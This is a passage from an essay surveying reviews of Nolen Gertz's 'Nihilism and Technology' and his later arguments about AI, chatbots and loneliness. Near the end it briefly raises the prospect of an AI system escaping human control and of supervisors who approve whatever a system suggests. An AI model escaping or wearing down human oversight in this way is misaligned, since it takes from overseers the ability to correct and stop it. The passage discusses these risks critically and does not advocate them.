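Sullins similarly can't see why Gertz stays faithful to Nietzsche's concept of nihilism instead of developing one better suited to the present. He thinks Gertz works to fit Nietzsche's ideas into places where they don't always apply. He also worries that new readers will get a misleading picture of Nietzsche, because Gertz makes little use of the scholarship. But he doesn't press this worry, since he considers Nietzsche one of the best philosophers to play with and thinks that anyone who claims to have the one true interpretation has missed the point.

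Miller goes further in Gertz's defence, comparing Nietzsche's role to that of Dante's Virgil and saying that even an invented Nietzsche could serve as the guide. This is a good answer to Nietzsche scholars but a weaker one to Sullins's point about fit, because Gertz also relies on Nietzsche for the causal claim that soothing remedies make people sicker. Nietzsche could be useful for organising the book's examples and still be wrong about that. He explained the effect by guilt, which most of Gertz's examples lack.

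Miller says the *Genealogy* falls short as an empirical account of where Christian morality came from and needs updating with current archaeology and anthropology. He also finds it hard to separate the Nietzsche who has hope for the whole species from the one who urges individuals to triumph over the weak. He thinks readers who distrust Nietzsche could learn from much of Gertz's analysis but might never pick up the book.

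The favourable reviews suggest that the book benefits from its use of Nietzsche. Poulos, who rejects Gertz's conclusions, still calls him "remarkably adept" at translating Nietzsche into things readers recognise. Greenaway praises the introduction to Nietzsche, the dry humour and Gertz's refusal to ask simply whether technology is good or bad. Umbrello (2020) admires the "graceful marriage" of Nietzsche and postphenomenology, which he says nobody had yet achieved for modern technology, and reads the book more as satire than as a dry academic text.

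Ma likes the vivid examples, especially the analysis of emojis, which she says makes readers question what a language is, much as the *Genealogy* made them question the value of their values. *Review of "Nihilism and technology by Nolen Gertz"* recommends the book as "an awakening read" about the numbing effects of technologies. The review appeared in a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists.

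These reviewers mostly praise the diagnosis. Gertz uses Nietzsche's ideas to treat Netflix, Kickstarter and a Twitter mob as versions of one habit, and a new concept might not have connected them so easily. Greenaway comes closest to endorsing the remedy. He thinks readers will finish the book better able to resist being numbed, though nobody has shown that they do.

### Christianity and the body

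Poulos objects that Gertz follows Nietzsche in treating all Christianity as dualist, that is, as holding that consciousness is good and the body is a bad place for it to be. He grants that much of modern Christianity adopted dualism. But Thomas Aquinas followed Aristotle, who held that the soul organises the living body and is continuous with it. On this view the material and the immaterial make up one world, and a believer need not long for another.

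Poulos extends the point to pity. Nietzsche and Gertz suspect that people who help others enjoy looking down on them. In the Christian tradition Poulos defends, pity starts from the belief that nobody can be reduced to nothing, so the helper has no grounds for feeling superior.

Gertz can concede most of this and keep his criticism of technology. That criticism requires only that some priests soothed people without curing them, as Nietzsche's ascetic priest does, even if many Christians lived differently. His definition of nihilism is harder to defend. Gertz says that people who look outside their lives for a source of meaning end up not living those lives. Poulos's Christians would answer that God is not outside their lives in that way, and Gertz would then have to look at how particular believers live before calling them nihilists.

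Poulos suggests that biblical faith, rather than Gertz's critical stance, might deliver what Gertz is looking for. Gertz would presumably reply that this is going back to the old church. Poulos gives readers who don't already share that faith little reason to take it up.

### What is on the screen

Jeroen Bouterse objects that Gertz, in his next book, *Nihilism* (2019), judges screens without asking what is on them. Gertz gave a good example of this in 2020, when he told del Val that existentialism hardly exists today except as something people "nihilistically pretend to care about" by watching a series like *The Good Place*. That series is a comedy about moral philosophy. Some people may watch it to put off a decision, but others may think harder about a promise because of it, and we can't tell them apart just by knowing that both are looking at a screen.

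The objection applies less well to *Nihilism and Technology*, where Gertz does complain about formulaic programmes. He also recommends consciousness-raising games, which shows that he thinks content can matter. So he could accept Bouterse's point and keep his theory, but he would have to withdraw some of his quicker judgements.

### Other philosophers of technology

Near the end of the book, Gertz discusses three contemporary philosophers: Vallor; Luciano Floridi, who writes on the ethics of information; and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who developed Ihde's approach further and was then Gertz's colleague at Twente. Sullins objects that Gertz equates them with Kevin Warwick, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, whom Sullins calls techno-utopian and transhumanist thinkers. Sullins finds this too quick and close to a straw man.

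The first three also differ from one another, but Sullins says they agree that technologies are part of what makes people human and that each technology should be judged by whether it helps people flourish. Gertz would probably welcome this approach, since he learned from Ihde to study particular technologies.

Gertz might reply that all six hope to use technology to make people better and that he is asking what "better" means. But Vallor had already asked that at the end of *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). In a passage Sullins quotes, she invokes Nietzsche against the transhumanists, who say a great deal about what they want to free people from and much less about what they want to "free us for". Gertz could still object that she builds her answer from Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics, inherited values that an active nihilist would want to question. That would be a serious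 disagreement, but he would need more than the five pages he spends on all six thinkers to argue it.

Vallor doesn't appear to have held it against Gertz. In an endorsement on the Wob page, she calls the book "provocative and unsettling" and describes it as a call to see social media as a seduction to nihilism. But an endorsement is not a considered reply, and Sullins's objection still holds.

Later scholarly discussion of the book is limited. Scalambrino's seven-page *Review of Nolen Gertz's Nihilism and Technology* (2018) appeared in a journal devoted to reviews and replies, but PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, lists no work that cites the review. Gertz presented the idea in 2016 on a panel about postphenomenological research, yet postphenomenologists seem to have published no sustained response to the book.

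*Beyond the means?*, a 2025 thesis from Radboud University, argues that Ihde and Verbeek undermined their own normative aims when they gave up Heidegger's idea that modern technology has an essence and studied particular devices instead. If that is right, Gertz had good reason to look beyond postphenomenology for a standard to judge technology by. But he also followed Ihde away from Heidegger, so the standard has to come from Nietzsche, and Gertz would need to defend it to people who are content with how they live.

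## How has the argument been applied to artificial intelligence?

Gertz published the first edition in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, but it already contained the argument he later applied to AI. Two of the transhumanists he criticised in it, Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, were also known for writing about superhuman machines. Kurzweil had predicted that people would merge with AI, and Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might escape human control.

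### A perfected human in God's place

Greenaway explains that transhumanists regard human flaws and limits as historical accidents rather than essential parts of being human. On this view, ageing is a fault that engineers might repair. Gertz objects that transhumanists have only put a perfected human in God's place. Umbrello describes this as keeping traditional values under "the façade of a radical techno-fix". Gertz counts transhumanists as passive nihilists because they don't ask what those values are worth.

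Transhumanism does resemble Christianity, but the resemblance supports Gertz's argument less than he needs it to. People wanted to escape death long before Christianity (the hero of the *Epic of Gilgamesh* goes looking for eternal life), so transhumanists need not have inherited the wish from the Church. They could also claim Nietzsche as an ally, since he too wanted people to surpass themselves. Gertz's best answer is probably that Nietzsche wanted people to create new values, whereas a cure for ageing would only give them more time. But someone who wants another fifty years to finish their work already has a purpose for that time.

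Gertz returns to the subject in a talk on death in films, planned for Lisbon in November 2026 and drawn from his forthcoming book *Cyber Cinema*. He argues in the abstract that films have taught people to see death as a "problem" for technology to solve (University of Twente, *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give talk in Lisbon on technology*, 2026). In *The Colossus of New York* (1958), for example, a surgeon tries to save his son by moving the son's brain into a robot.

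Gertz sees films about AI as showing how lifeless people become when a machine runs their lives. In *Alphaville* (1965), people ruled by a supercomputer can no longer think for themselves and treat executions as entertainment. In *Zardoz* (1974), an AI has made people immortal, and they are desperate to die.

Gertz is wrong to say that *The Colossus of New York* came decades before anyone discussed transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley published an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957, and the physicist J. D. Bernal had imagined living brains in mechanical bodies in 1929. The film-makers may have taken the idea from the scientists. *Zardoz* is also poor evidence that a very long life would be empty, because it shows only how a director in 1974 imagined immortality.

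### "The AI Christ"

The updated edition of *Nihilism and Technology* came out in June 2024. It keeps the nine original chapters and adds a tenth, "The AI Christ", a pun on Nietzsche's *The Antichrist*. The publisher's description lists three new topics: why there is no such thing as AI, why ChatGPT ought not to exist, and why nihilism can't solve climate change.

The publisher states these conclusions without giving Gertz's reasons for them, but sketches the general idea. Faced with environmental disaster, people hope that technologies they once thought impossible will rescue them. They have looked to "superhuman beings" for rescue before, and the danger is in using "technological fantasies" to escape from reality. This closely resembles the argument against transhumanism, with AI in place of the perfected human. In another description of the edition, the publisher adds that Gertz asks what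 "truth" and "progress" now mean.

Catastrophe seems more prominent in the new edition. In Umbrello's reading of the 2018 book, the danger of technology lies in daily habits rather than in existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In 2024 the publisher called environmental disaster an "existential threat". The two positions are compatible if a habit of waiting for rescue keeps people from dealing with the threat. The habit would then harm everyone, including people who don't share it.

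Gertz's conclusion that ChatGPT shouldn't exist at all is harder to reconcile with Ihde's idea, which Gertz accepts, that no technology has a fixed essence. If a laptop can be an escape for one person and a tool for another, a chatbot presumably can be too. To justify his conclusion, Gertz would need to find a fault in every use of ChatGPT, object to how OpenAI makes it, or show that the harmful uses outweigh the rest.

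### The debate with Cukier

Gertz discusses the hope that AI will rescue people in "The day the AI dream died", an article for the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British organisation that stages philosophy debates. According to the article's introduction, AI was promised as a solution to all present and future problems but has disappointed, and "the hype has started to wear off". The introduction also includes Gertz's main suspicion, that people rely on AI more to escape from problems than to solve them.

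Gertz begins with a debate in which Kenneth Cukier, an editor at The Economist, called his view of technology needlessly pessimistic. This was probably *Do we need technological progress?*, which appears on the institute's podcast, Philosophy for Our Times, and also features the historian Caitjan Gainty. Cukier said that technology had largely caused the world's great problems, citing the Industrial Revolution and gunpowder, but that it would also help people overcome problems such as climate change. He admitted that he might even be "Panglossian", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best.

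The fact that technology caused a problem is no reason to think technology will solve it; gunpowder, for example, did not end war. Cukier's argument would be stronger if he pointed to particular technologies, such as solar panels, which have become far cheaper. But panels reduce emissions only where someone decides to build them instead of burning coal. A government that makes this decision relies on technology without evading a hard choice, while one that delays because a future AI may find something better is behaving as Gertz describes. Cukier, at least in the words Gertz quotes, said only that technology will help, and people can believe that while still making hard choices.

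### Whether the promise has faded

The article's title and introduction suggest that AI has disappointed people. Gertz suspects that people use AI to avoid reality, a claim that needs different evidence from the first.

The first looks wrong, at least about what AI can do. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. In 2022 the company released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

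When Gertz denies that AI exists, he can't mean that no machine does work of this kind. Because of AlphaFold, people who expect AI to help with hard scientific problems can now point to results, so it is less plausible to call their expectation a fantasy. But AlphaFold's success doesn't show that people were wrong to feel disappointed with other AI products, and it doesn't fulfil the larger promise, since knowing a protein's shape doesn't remove carbon from the air.

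Greenaway says people put up with frustrating devices in the hope that next year's model will make the relationship worthwhile. New AI models often can do what earlier ones couldn't. Gertz could reply that a more capable model still can't relieve anyone of deciding how to live. His theory implies that better AI is more tempting, because people can hand more of their decisions to it.

The title of his more recent lecture, "Irresistible Artificial Intelligence", therefore suits the theory better. Gertz was to give the lecture at Wageningen University on 27 October 2026. The University of Twente's announcement, *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give Studium Generale lecture on AI* (2026), says that AI can help people study, teach and do research, but suggests that it may attract them because it lets them "avoid deep existential questions", and that this may make their lives less meaningful.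 The audience would also consider what AI changes about being a student or an academic.

A student who has a chatbot write every essay may well be avoiding the question of whether they care about the subject. But AI can also force such questions on people who might otherwise never have asked them. If a model proves a conjecture that a mathematician has spent ten years on, the mathematician has to ask what the work was for, and whether understanding a proof is worth as much as finding one.

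### Talking to a machine

In *ChatGPT*, a 2023 article about chatbots and loneliness, Gertz calls the wish to talk to a machine disturbing but understandable. He first considers the unflattering explanation that people who prefer a chatbot to a person want someone to talk at. He compares this to playing catch with a brick wall. The ball comes back, but the wall didn't throw it, and its path surprises only a player who doesn't understand geometry.

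He then gives a kinder explanation. People converse partly to get beyond their own experience, and a chatbot might serve this purpose as well as a person, or better, since people are often too polite to say anything unexpected. Users may also feel less shame with a machine, as they would with a baby or a cat, and so confess things they would hide from someone whose reaction they feared.

The comparison with a wall combines two claims. The first, that a chatbot returns only what the user puts in, is hard to maintain when models can solve problems that their users can't. The second is that no one is giving the answers. This matters more for loneliness, because a lonely person may want to be known by someone, and a surprising answer doesn't provide that.

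Confessing to a chatbot recalls Nietzsche's priest, but the priest told sufferers that they were to blame, whereas Gertz says that chatbots "do not judge us for our sins". A chatbot could therefore soothe people without adding the guilt that, in Nietzsche's account, made them sicker. If talking to one does make people worse off, it must do so in some other way. Researchers could test, for example, whether people who confess to a chatbot feel enough relief to put off a difficult conversation with a friend.

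### Evidence about users

Chatbots have spread at a time when many people are lonely. In the BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds with entities*, Susan Shelmerdine and Matthew Nour note that the US Surgeon General declared a loneliness epidemic in 2023, and that nearly half of British adults feel lonely at least occasionally. They also cite a study in which a third of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction. That figure does not show whether those teenagers lack friends or are avoiding anything.

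AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* describes a study of adults in which heavy users of ChatGPT reported more loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, whether they typed or spoke to it. At low and moderate use, people who spoke to it were less lonely and dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use.

The correlation with loneliness may arise because heavy use makes people lonelier or because lonely people use the chatbot more. Fang, one of the researchers, said it remained to be seen which. Something else, such as a move to a new city or a long illness, may also cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. Apps built for companionship may have different effects from ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not tune for emotional support.

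In interviews for Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, chatbot users often began by making clear that they knew the chatbot wasn't real. One, who had lived outside the United States, blamed American life for the time they spent alone and said they were turning "more and more" to ChatGPT. They said life in the United States was unfulfilling, however much money people made, because "there's no real human interaction".

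This person doesn't seem to be evading reality, since they know what the chatbot is, what they are missing and why. Gertz might reply that people can know all this and still be evading reality, as the television viewers he describes worry about becoming zombies and keep watching. But a lonely person can't make a friend simply by deciding to, the way a viewer can turn off the television. They may be using the chatbot because nothing better is available that evening.

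de Wynter, in *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT*, analysed conversations in which people used ChatGPT for something other than the tasks its maker advertises. In those that counted as lonely, users sought advice or validation 37% of the time. Gertz would need to separate the two. Someone who wants a chatbot to approve a decision they are afraid to examine fits his account, while someone who asks for arguments against the decision is doing what he recommends. de Wynter has a more practical concern, which is that people bring their loneliness to a service not designed for it. Earlier research had suggested that language models might relieve loneliness, so the effect may depend on the product and how people use it.

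None of this research measures whether people avoid the hard questions in their lives, which is Gertz's concern. Loneliness doesn't show this, because lonely and sociable people alike can face such questions or avoid them. A better test would start with people who have named a decision that matters to them, such as whether to change careers. Researchers could give half of them an AI system to talk to and ask everyone six months later whether they had decided, and why. If those with the AI more often put off the decision, or could give only the AI's reasons for it, that would support Gertz's account. If they decided sooner and could explain themselves better, that would count against it.

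### Motives and danger

Even good evidence of evasion would not settle whether AI is dangerous. The University of Twente lists another 2023 article by Gertz with the subtitle "Jacques Ellul on AI's real threat to humanity", which suggests that the threats people usually discuss are less real. But people's reasons for wanting a technology don't determine what it can do. An AI system might escape human control whether its makers wanted a new God, money or a cure for cancer. Judging how likely this is requires evidence about the system and its safeguards.

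People's motives can still affect how much harm a dangerous system does. Many plans for safe AI rely on people to check what a system proposes and stop it when necessary. If Gertz is right that people want to avoid making decisions, some of these supervisors will approve whatever the system suggests, especially once it is usually right. The daily habits that Umbrello contrasts with existential risks would then contribute to those risks.

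Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* contains both dangers. The organisers of a conference on the philosophy of AI in Ingolstadt, where Shelley set part of the novel, chose Gertz as a keynote speaker for October 2026. They read the novel as a warning about creating agents that people don't understand and that don't share their values (University of Twente, *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give keynote at Frankenstein and AI*, 2026). Victor Frankenstein also runs out of the room on the night his creature comes to life. He is relieved to find it gone the next day and doesn't go looking for it.
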